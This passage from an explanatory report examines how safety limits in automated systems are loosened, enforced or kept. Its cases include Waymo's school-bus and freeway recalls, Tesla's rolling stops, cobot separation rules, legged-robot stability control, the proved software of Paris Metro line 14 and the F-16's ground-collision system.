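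### Stopping for school buses, then setting off again

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and to stay stopped. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It followed media reports about an incident in Atlanta, where video showed a Waymo driving around a school bus while children were getting off.

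Waymo explained the fault in the recall notice it filed with NHTSA that December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road while the bus's stop arm was still out.

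The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

In the filing, Waymo attributes the fault to the new prediction method and never blames its push for assertiveness. The feature that made the cars move was older than the faulty release. Still, the behavior resembles that push, since Ludwick wanted cars that did not hold up traffic, and the cars' software prioritized not holding up a bus over waiting for it. The faulty release also reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the same month as the San Bruno U-turn. But the similar aim and timing are only weak evidence of a common cause.

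The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo refused, saying its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 illegal passes by late January 2026, some of them after the December recall.

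One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that met a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The software was cautious enough to stop and check, but like Uber's test car in Tempe, it relied on a person who made a mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers easier to believe, although driving better than average is not a legal excuse.

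On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The problem therefore continued, but this doesn't show that it got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and almost a year has passed since the update. The query is also not a finding that the update failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog that examined NHTSA's notice.

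### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly put avoiding some other hazard first. The second explanation, like the school-bus fault, is a mistake in ranking two safety goals.

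Waymo restricted its freeway driving after both sets of incidents, before deciding on a recall. It began installing new software on 16 June. The cars now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which is a return to caution. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

The incursions started again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permit, barred the company from the state's freeways starting on 11 November. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent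 hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and said the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective work.

Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in every city, including those outside California's jurisdiction. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it follows a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

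### Did less caution mean more crashes?

Waymo compares the crash rates of its driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated. These figures count crashes regardless of fault.

They show that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do, but a car can become less safe and still be much safer than human drivers. It is better to compare Waymo's cars before and after the change of style. The data in Waymo's earlier edition of the same page end in December 2025, so subtracting its counts from those in the newer edition gives the counts for the first half of 2026. The counts below are reconstructed from the published rates and exclude Atlanta, for which the earlier edition gave no results.

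| | To December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 122 | 54 |
| Per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Crashes with an airbag inflated | 48 | 30 |
| Per million miles | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Injury crashes became less frequent and airbag crashes more frequent. At the earlier rates, 92 million miles would have produced about 66 injury crashes and 26 airbag crashes, so chance could account for both differences. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with serious injuries or deaths by December and no more by June, though the company lists severity as "unknown" until it has the police report.

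If bolder lane changes were hurting people, the injuries would probably show up in sideways collisions between vehicles. Waymo's count of these injury crashes rose only from 10 to 12 in the half-year, while the human benchmark rose from 44 to 68. Its weakest category is front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes and are only 48% below the human rate. Other drivers may be more likely to hit a hesitant car from behind, so some assertiveness could prevent injuries. But these totals don't separate crashes in which a Waymo was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

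The comparison has several weaknesses. Waymo gave no date for the change in driving style, and people were noticing it by September 2025, so the earlier column includes some of the more assertive driving. The mix of roads the fleet drove was also different in 2026. Outside evidence is too old to settle the question. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers. Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin. EVMagz reports that Waymo had driven only 3.2 million miles there even by June 2025, so the higher rate is probably based on few crashes.

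Waymo's published record therefore gives no good evidence that the more assertive cars crash more on city streets, though it could not reveal a small increase. It provides less evidence about freeways, because the human benchmark excludes them. It also misses rule-breaking that happens to hurt nobody. A car can pass 20 stopped school buses without adding a crash to the table, just as Bayer's operators opened a valve early many times before the explosion. A regulator has to count violations to detect dangers like these.

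### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's loosened rule was much more specific. In October 2020 the company added a "rolling stop" feature to a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach without stopping. According to Tesla's recall filing, the car could do this only if the driver had enabled the feature, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to have a clear view and detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

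A car at 5.6 mph that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about half a metre. The main danger was that the cameras would miss someone, and a full stop gives the software more time to detect them. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but it is illegal. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the rolling-stop feature through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and chief executive Elon Musk said there had been no safety issue.

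A year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the same software could behave unsafely around junctions, including by entering one with a stop sign without stopping completely. Tesla had switched off the feature that explicitly allowed rolling stops, but other parts of the software could still produce them.

Version 12 of Tesla's software, which reached customers widely in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on video of people driving. Engineers could find the rolling-stop rule in the older software and turn it off, but a network that imitates people has no such rule to remove and will tend to learn their rolling stops. Engineers can train it on more examples of full stops and test the result, but to restore an explicit limit they would need to add a separate safety filter that makes the car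 stop.

Tesla also lets drivers choose how assertively the car drives. In 2021 it offered profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and said the car might perform rolling stops in Assertive. In October 2025 it added Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. NHTSA said that it was asking Tesla for information and that the driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, before Mad Max was introduced, the agency had opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driving software had run red lights or driven against traffic. Offering a choice of profiles makes it harder to say who loosened a limit, because Tesla writes the options and the driver picks one.

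### Restoring a limit after release

NHTSA does not approve driving software before companies release it, so it usually acts after something has gone wrong. Its main tool is the recall, which is fast when the fix is a software update. In the school-bus recall, Waymo updated its 3,067 cars in 12 days and finished more than three weeks before it filed the notice, so the filing itself did not change how the cars drove. It did require Waymo to put in writing what was wrong, what the new software would do and when every car had it. NHTSA could then compare later incidents with that date, which is how its 2026 query began.

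A recall also lets the company decide how to fix the fault. Waymo changed its software after the incidents in May, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. When a company doesn't yet know how to correct a fault, it can restrict where or when the cars drive. After its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA (2026) records these changes as an interim remedy and asks the company to describe the full one.

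California can impose such a restriction itself, because Waymo needs the state's permit to operate. The DMV issued its order within days of the November incidents and did not have to wait for anyone to find the fault. The order also shifted the burden of proof to Waymo. NHTSA has to investigate whether an update failed, whereas Waymo now has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order is crude, since it bans every freeway trip to prevent a small number of dangerous ones. But Waymo loses business for as long as the ban lasts, which gives it a strong reason to solve the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department has set no date for a decision.

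Local authorities have much less power. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away, and the $300 tickets it issued are too small to matter to a company of that size. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo in September 2025, California law did not yet let them ticket a driverless car. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's loudspeaker and told them the company would look into it.

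## Robots: certified limits on shared-workspace arms and stability rules for walking machines

Waymo and Tesla set their own limits on how boldly their cars drive, so they could loosen them with a software update. A firm that puts a robot arm beside its workers, by contrast, starts from published safety limits and must reassess the risks if it changes the installation. For decades, engineers planned each step of a walking robot using a mathematical rule that kept its feet flat on the floor. Many have since replaced the rule with neural networks, which make the robots walk faster and cope better with rough ground.

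### Touching gently or keeping apart

Most industrial robot arms work behind fences. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms designed to work without a fence. *KI-basierte und humanoide Robotik* (Kraus, 2026) puts cobots at 12% of the 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, or about 65,000.

In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for using robot arms that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive framework for such arms and says that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main robot standard, has absorbed part of it. The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, very weak arms usually need safety functions of only performance level b, the second lowest of five levels. Nearly all other arms must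 meet the stricter requirements that used to apply to every robot.

One way to protect a person near a moving arm is power and force limiting, which lets the arm touch people but caps how hard. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of these limits, explains that they rest on pain thresholds, which differ from one part of the body to another. A simple model treats the collision as a mass hitting a spring. If m is the effective mass of the arm and body part together, k the stiffness of the flesh and F the largest force allowed, the energy of motion ½mv² must not exceed the energy F²/(2k) that the flesh can absorb. The highest permitted speed is therefore

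v = F/√(mk)

With illustrative round numbers (10 kg, 25,000 N/m and 150 N), the arm may move at 0.3 m/s. If it holds something so narrow that the pressure becomes painful at 75 N, the permitted speed halves to 0.15 m/s. A padded gripper is therefore allowed to move faster than one holding a screwdriver.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that installers typically choose one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace. If an arm could hit someone's face, it always moves slowly enough to make that collision safe, even if the risk arises only once a month.

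The other way is speed and separation monitoring, a safety filter that keeps the arm from touching anyone while it moves. A sensor, often a laser scanner, monitors the floor around the robot, and the robot slows down or, as a fallback, stops when someone comes too close.

### Working out a separation distance

The robot must stop before the person can reach it, so the required distance has to cover the movement of both. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which for constant speeds comes to

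S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. If the system does not measure the person's speed, v_h is set to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

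The table assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 3.3 m/s², and 0.3 metres for C and Z together. All distances are in metres.

| Robot speed | Person's approach | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | C and Z | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.22 |

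A faster robot takes longer to stop, which gives a person more time to walk towards it. When the robot moves at 1 m/s, the person's approach accounts for more than half the required distance, even though most people near a robot are standing at a bench. If the system could measure the person's speed and found it to be 0.8 m/s, the required distance would fall from 1.19 to 0.87 metres.

Published examples can make the distance look much smaller. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a common cobot, the UR10e, at 5 m/s. But this figure leaves out C and the error in the person's position, and the only reaction time it includes is the robot's own 4 milliseconds. It also assumes the arm stops within 5 cm in a tenth of a second, but an arm braking steadily from 5 m/s would travel 25 cm in that time.

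### What the distance costs

In the laboratory, a fixed separation distance between robot and person can greatly lengthen a task. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Scalera and colleagues in which a controller that continuously resized the safety zones cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed version of the ISO rule. But the experiment assumed that the controller always knew exactly where the person was.

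*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that solders cables to motors on a production line at the robot maker Neuromeka. Its developers thought distance-based rules were often too conservative for tight workspaces and hard to apply where objects block the sensor's view. They instead used a neural network that predicts the space an obstacle occupies from laser measurements, so that the robot can keep its speed, slow down or stop.

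Swapping a certified scanner for such a network would count as a replacement in the sense used here, because the argument for the network's safety is weaker. The developers trained it partly in simulation, where moving boxes stood in for people. After the simulated training it detected obstacles that weren't there, so they added just under eight minutes of real recordings. Nobody was near the robot during those recordings, so the network could learn from them what to ignore but not how to detect people. The robot's own collision stop remains as a second safeguard.

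Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, made a separation zone less restrictive without weakening the safety argument. They installed cameras in two working robot cells to record where people went. Operators mostly stayed in a small area in front of the workpiece, but passers-by caused nuisance interventions when they crossed the edge of the zone and stopped the robot. In one cell, the team's software proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the separation formula.

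A smaller zone usually requires a slower robot. Under the assumptions behind the table above, this cut would lower the permitted speed from 1.57 to 1.27 m/s, so any extra output would have to come from fewer stops. Productivity in the two cells rose by 9% on average. Two cells are too few to generalise from, and confidentiality agreements kept the team from publishing the full data.

The two companies were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change meant a new risk assessment. The team found no other test customers. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German system integrators, the firms that install robots. Three-quarters said safety standards limit what cobots can achieve, yet only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. The cost of certification, which discourages firms from buying cautious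 controllers, may therefore also discourage them from loosening the ones they have. This deterrent is weaker where a worker can bypass a safeguard without telling an assessor.

### Cobots that rarely collaborate

People and cobots seem to work on the same part only rarely, although advertisements show them doing so. Salunkhe, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Hype Cycle of Collaborative Robot Applications*, surveyed 78 people from 15 Swedish and Danish organisations, 19 of whom had put a cobot to use. The counts below, reconstructed from rounded percentages, show which arrangement those 19 said suited their application.

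| Arrangement | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Robot in a fenced cell | 2 |
| Side by side without a fence, separate workspaces | 9 |
| Shared workspace, taking turns | 6 |
| Shared workspace, both working at once on different things | 2 |
| Both working at once on the same component | 0 |

The sample is small, and colleagues may have described the same robot, but other evidence points the same way. Nine manufacturing experts interviewed for *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020) said that in most applications people did little more with the cobot than press start and stop. *Working with Bounded Collaboration* (Cheon, Schneiders and Skov, 2022) examined 115 company cases and interviewed 14 manufacturers and users, and concluded that the promised collaboration is only partial and limited. The European workplace-safety encyclopedia OSHwiki cites the International Federation of Robotics for the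 view that most people and cobots work independently or in turn.

The safety limits could be one reason for this. Ten of the 19 cobot users in the Nordic survey said the robots fell short on requirements such as speed, reach or acceptance by operators, but the question did not separate these complaints. Many firms may never have wanted close collaboration. An Austrian parliamentary briefing, ÖAW's *Cobots* (2023), notes that cobots cost less than ordinary industrial robots and are easier to program. Those advantages are reason enough for a small firm to buy one and let it work alone.

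It is unknown how many firms add fences or scanners specifically to gain speed. In Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), a survey of 203 European experts, more than 40% of those who answered the question on protective measures reported using laser scanners, light curtains or limits on the robot's movement. The survey does not give their reasons. The trade magazine Motion and Mechatronics writes that a main reason to add safety sensors is to let a cobot run faster when nobody is near. It gives 250 mm/s as the limit for a cobot without these sensors, but the contact rule has no single speed limit because the permitted speed depends on the body part and the contact area.

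A firm that fences its cobot replaces one protection with another. Someone outside a sound fence is at least as safe as someone beside a force-limited arm, so this is not abandonment as defined here, even though the firm no longer uses the force limiting it paid for. The fence does bring back the temptation to bypass the interlock on its gate. Aircraft engineers treat such layouts as alternatives from the start. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, for example, compares a fence, fixed sensors and a safety zone that moves with the robot for the same fastening job.

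### Why early humanoids walked with bent knees

Two-legged robots, unlike bolted-down arms, can fall over. The floor can push up on a robot's feet but cannot hold them down. Its total push therefore acts somewhere within the area the feet enclose, which engineers call the support polygon. When the robot stands on one foot, this is the area under the sole.

The zero-moment point (ZMP) is the point on the ground where the floor's push has no tendency to tip the robot forwards, backwards or sideways. *Bipedal locomotion using geometric techniques* (2024) dates its introduction to Miomir Vukobratović in 1968. For a robot whose centre of mass stays at a constant height h, its position is

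p = x − (h/g)a

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, a its horizontal acceleration and g the acceleration due to gravity. If p lies inside the support polygon, the floor can supply the push that the planned motion needs, and the foot stays flat. If the formula puts p outside, the floor cannot supply it, and the foot starts to tip over its edge.

If a walking robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, directly over the ankle, and its heel extends 8 cm behind the ankle, its toes will lift when it accelerates forwards at more than 0.87 m/s². It can accelerate harder by leaning forwards first, but then it has to be able to stop the lean.

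*Dynamic Walking* (2020), a review of two-legged robots, explains how engineers turned this into a walking method. They planned a ZMP path that stayed inside the support polygon for the next several steps, then calculated the joint angles that would produce it. Japan's WABIAN and HRP robots and Korea's HUBO walked this way.

The bent knees come mainly from keeping the centre of mass level, which makes the equations easy to solve. If a robot has legs 80 cm long and takes 50 cm steps, each foot is 25 cm horizontally from the hips when both are on the ground, so the hips can be at most 76 cm high. To stay at that height when one leg is directly underneath, the robot has to bend that knee by about 36 degrees. Walking in this constant half-squat strains the motors. A straight knee also complicates calculating the joint angles, because near full extension a small change in leg length requires a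 very fast knee movement.

Robots that follow the ZMP rule walk flat-footed because a robot on its toes has a support polygon only a few centimetres long, which leaves little room for error. People roll over their toes and tip forwards at every step, then catch themselves with the other foot. The ZMP rule forbids this even though it is usually safe, so the rule is conservative in the same sense as the filter on the cart.

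ZMP control also reduced speed, though fast movement was still possible. Honda's ASIMO, which used ZMP control, walked at 1.6 km/h when it was introduced in 2000. By 2011 a later version could run at 9 km/h, with brief moments when neither foot touched the ground and the ZMP did not exist.

### Letting the robot tip

A robot that may tip needs some other way to tell whether it can avoid a fall. One answer is the capture point, which *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) describes as a place where the robot can step to come to a complete stop. In the simple model above, it lies at

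c = x + v√(h/g)

where v is the speed of the centre of mass. Suppose a shove sends the same robot forwards at 0.6 m/s, and its toes are 12 cm in front of the ankle. The capture point is 18 cm ahead, beyond the toes, so the robot cannot stop by pressing down with its foot. If it needs 0.3 seconds to take a step, the capture point will by then have moved to about 29 cm, and a foot placed there can still stop the fall. Without stepping, the robot could have survived a shove to only about 0.4 m/s.

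Engineers therefore let software choose where and when to step. One approach, model predictive control, searches for the best movements over the next second or so and repeats the search many times a second. *Capture Point Trajectories for Reduced Knee Bend using Step Time Optimization* (2017) used the timing of steps to straighten the legs. Another approach, hybrid zero dynamics, gives up the ZMP rule but still lets engineers design a repeating gait and prove, on a model of the robot, that small disturbances die out from step to step.

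*Reinforcement Learning Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2018) notes that these methods still relied on accurate models of the robot. In reinforcement learning, a neural network improves by trial and error, so engineers don't have to design the gait by hand, but training can take millions of samples. Simulators made this practical, because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without breaking. Engineers vary the simulated floor, the robot's weight and the shoves it receives, so that the network learns to cope with conditions they cannot measure exactly. The 2018 paper combined both approaches by building the structure of hybrid zero dynamics into the learning.

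In 2022 Oregon State University reported that its robot Cassie had run 100 metres in 24.73 seconds (14.6 km/h) under a learned controller. That is about nine times ASIMO's walking speed in 2000, but much of the difference comes from the hardware. Cassie is a pair of light legs with no upper body, and its motors are two decades newer. The university's researchers also trained Cassie to climb stairs by feel, without cameras. A planner that requires the floor's position as input cannot do this.

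Endurance lagged behind speed. Cassie covered 5 km in about 53 minutes in 2021 and fell twice, once because a computer overheated and once because its operators asked for too sharp a turn. In April 2025, 21 humanoids started a half-marathon in Beijing, and most did not finish. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes and fell once.

### What the ZMP rule had guaranteed

With the ZMP method, an engineer could check a planned movement before the robot made it. A learned controller turns sensor readings into motor commands moment by moment, so it has no such plan to check, and nothing in the network corresponds to the condition that p stays inside the support polygon. Switching from the ZMP method to a learned controller is therefore replacement in the sense used here, and engineers switched mainly to improve performance.

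However, the guarantee covered only a model with a known floor, no slipping and no unexpected shove. ASIMO fell on a staircase during a public demonstration in 2006. On uneven ground, a learned controller may well fall less often than a ZMP planner, though nobody can prove much about how it will behave. The rule also protected the robot more than the people around it, and the engineers who dropped it were improving their own research machines. At Bayer, by contrast, operators bypassed an interlock that protected them from an explosion.

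Developers now rely on testing for much of the assurance that the calculation used to provide. They run the controller through simulated falls and shoves, then push the real robot and count how often it falls. These counts are weak evidence about rare failures. If a robot withstands 100 independent shoves without falling, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. That result applies only to shoves like those in the test, and developers need to repeat the tests when they retrain the network.

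### Standards for robots that fall when switched off

An arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it has stopped, and its brakes hold it there without power. Cutting power to a balancing robot makes it fall, so the standard fallback for industrial machines is itself a hazard. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can topple onto someone 1.7 metres away, which is farther than the 1.19 metres calculated above for an arm moving at 1 m/s. If it fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s.

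IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when still. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, balancing robots were already in use, but existing standards did not cover them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

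Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Novanta supplies robot components and takes part in the working group. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft open for consultation, so a finished standard is unlikely before 2028. ISO says it will cover two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A second part, on installing the robots for particular jobs, will follow.

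Buyers are cautious in the meantime. Fraunhofer IPA asked people whether humanoids could be used safely in their facilities. Of the 97 who answered, 54% saw additional safety challenges, 33% were unsure how to use them safely, and only 13% expected no extra difficulty.

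## Verified controllers that stayed in use: Paris Metro line 14 and the F-16's ground-collision system

Roboticists gave up the ZMP rule because it kept their machines slow and flat-footed, but other strongly assured controllers have stayed in use. On Paris Metro line 14, software that its builders proved correct has run driverless trains since October 1998. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The F-16 system is not formally verified, so its assurance is weaker, but it is a good test of whether people keep a safety controller because pilots can switch it off.

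### How the B method works

RATP, the Paris transport operator, chose the B method for its first driverless line. Developers using B write a program as a series of increasingly detailed mathematical models and prove that each one is consistent with the one before. *The big picture*, a set of slides about Atelier B, the method's main software tool, traces RATP's decision to problems on line D of Lyon's metro. Planners there decided to automate the line during construction, and the automatic pilot ran into budget and schedule trouble before its completion in 1992.

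A program that reserves sections of track for trains makes a simple example (it is not line 14's code). The developer starts with an abstract specification, in which each train t has a set R(t) of reserved sections. An invariant, a condition that must always hold, rules out sharing:

R(t) ∩ R(u) = ∅ for any two different trains t and u

One operation adds a section s to R(t), provided s is not already in any train's set. At this stage the developer has decided what the operation must achieve, but not how a computer will do it.

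The tool then generates proof obligations, the theorems that must be true if the model is sound. One here is that if no two sets overlap and s is in none of them, the sets still don't overlap after s joins R(t). That is easy to prove. If the developer had forgotten to require that s be free, the theorem would be false, and the developer would discover the mistake when the proof failed, before anyone ran the program.

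The next step is refinement, in which the developer replaces the sets with something a computer can store, such as a list called "owner" that records the number of the train that has reserved each section, or 0 if none has. A linking condition connects the two models: s is in R(t) exactly when owner(s) = t. New proof obligations require every change to the list to match one that the abstract model allows. Others cover ordinary programming errors, such as reading past the end of the list. A large program may go through several refinements.

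Once the model contains only instructions a computer can carry out, a translator turns it into code. On line 14 the code was in Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

How much the proof establishes depends on the specification. If a developer copied the algorithm into the specification, the proof would show only that the program matches itself. People also write the first model from requirements in ordinary language, and the method cannot detect a requirement that they misunderstood or left out. The proof also assumes that the computer executes the code correctly. To address this, Matra Transport International, which built line 14's control system, ran the software on a coded processor, which attaches check codes to the data. A computing error produces an invalid code, and the equipment can then fall back to a safe state.

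### The proof effort and the fault record

Météor, the line 14 project, needed over 110,000 lines of B models, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada, according to *Safe and Reliable Metro Platform Screen Doors*. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, later put the number of proof obligations at 27,800. The tool proved about 92% of them automatically. People had to guide it through the remaining 2,250 or so, which took about seven person-months, or roughly 15 proofs per working day. This was little work for a new metro line, but it excludes the much larger job of writing the models.

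The platform-door paper also reports that nobody found a bug in the proved software after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP manager who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY develops and sells the B tool, so it has a commercial interest in this record. The record covers only the proved software, not the rest of the railway's equipment.

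CLEARSY adds that train-control software "initially developed" with B still runs the line after its 2024 extension. It gives no figure for how much of the 1998 code remains, so the evidence that the method survived is stronger than the evidence that the original program did.

### Other lines and other countries

Alstom used B for software in KVB, the train-protection system that the French national railway fitted to thousands of trains from the early 1990s. Siemens kept using B after it took over Matra's railway business. *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes the method's use on New York's Canarsie line. For New York's Flushing line, engineers proved safety properties of the whole train-control system, not just its software. When they did the same for the city's general signalling specifications, reusing earlier models cut the work by more than half.

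A proved program still depends on facts about where it is installed. Siemens's software for the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, relied on properties of the track layout that engineers had to check against the real network. B's usual prover ran out of memory on about 80 of these properties, so people checked them by hand, which took about a month. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* reports that a different tool later checked all of the roughly 300 properties in minutes and found the same faults in the data. Without these checks, the software would have had a valid proof but used a false description of the track, like the cart with the wrong braking figure. The checks also have to be quick, because engineers must repeat them whenever the track changes.

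### Why the proved software lasted

The most obvious explanation, though only a partial one, is that line 14 has no drivers to switch the controller off. Staff can still drive trains by hand when necessary, but nobody spends each shift being interrupted by the system. Other factors must matter too, because KVB supervises human drivers and trains on the Canarsie line still carry an operator.

The controller also helps the railway run more trains. When RATP converted line 1 to driverless running, the shortest interval between trains fell from 105 to 85 seconds, raising the maximum from 34 to 42 trains per hour. The gain comes from automation, and unproved software might have achieved it too. But RATP needed strong evidence of safety before it could remove the drivers, so the proof helped it get the extra capacity.

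Proving the software also did not make the trains slower. The B method shows that a program meets its specification, which can be as permissive as the engineers can justify. The assumed braking rate limits the line's capacity by the same amount whether or not anyone proves the code. Matra spent engineering time on the proof before the line opened, whereas the operators at Bayer's plant had to deal with their interlock at every start-up. Loosening or removing Matra's software afterwards would not have recovered that time.

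RATP was also in a good position to make this investment. Atelier B describes a five-year, €3 million programme in which RATP, the French national railway and a transport research institute turned a prototype proof tool into an industrial one. RATP specified the line, paid for it and has run it ever since, so it kept the benefits. By contrast, privatisation disrupted British Rail's plans for automatic train protection.

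French authorities were willing to accept proof as evidence. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems*, they use "certified" mainly to mean that a system conforms to its specification, whether or not it works properly, and "qualified" to mean that it is certified and works. They qualified later B-based controllers for platform doors, designed for SIL 3 and SIL 4, on this stricter basis. RATP has also extended the approach beyond B and Siemens. *Safety Demonstration for a Rail Signaling Application in Nominal and Degraded Modes* (Mota, Dmitrieva and colleagues) describes a different proof process that RATP and Thales used for signalling on RATP's network.

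With so few cases, these explanations are hard to separate. Lille's driverless metro opened in 1983, before the B method existed, and has also kept running without drivers. Line 14 shows that a proved controller can last for decades, but it is weak evidence that the proof made it last.

### Waiting until recovery can barely be delayed

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that 75% of F-16 pilots who die in crashes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain and make them pass out, and at night or in cloud a pilot can lose track of which way is up. Audible warnings are little use in either state, so Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the aircraft out of danger itself.

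*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes the calculation. The aircraft's computer scans the area ahead on an onboard digital map of ground heights, sorts the points by distance and keeps only the highest in each distance band. This produces a simple profile in which a peak slightly to one side appears straight ahead.

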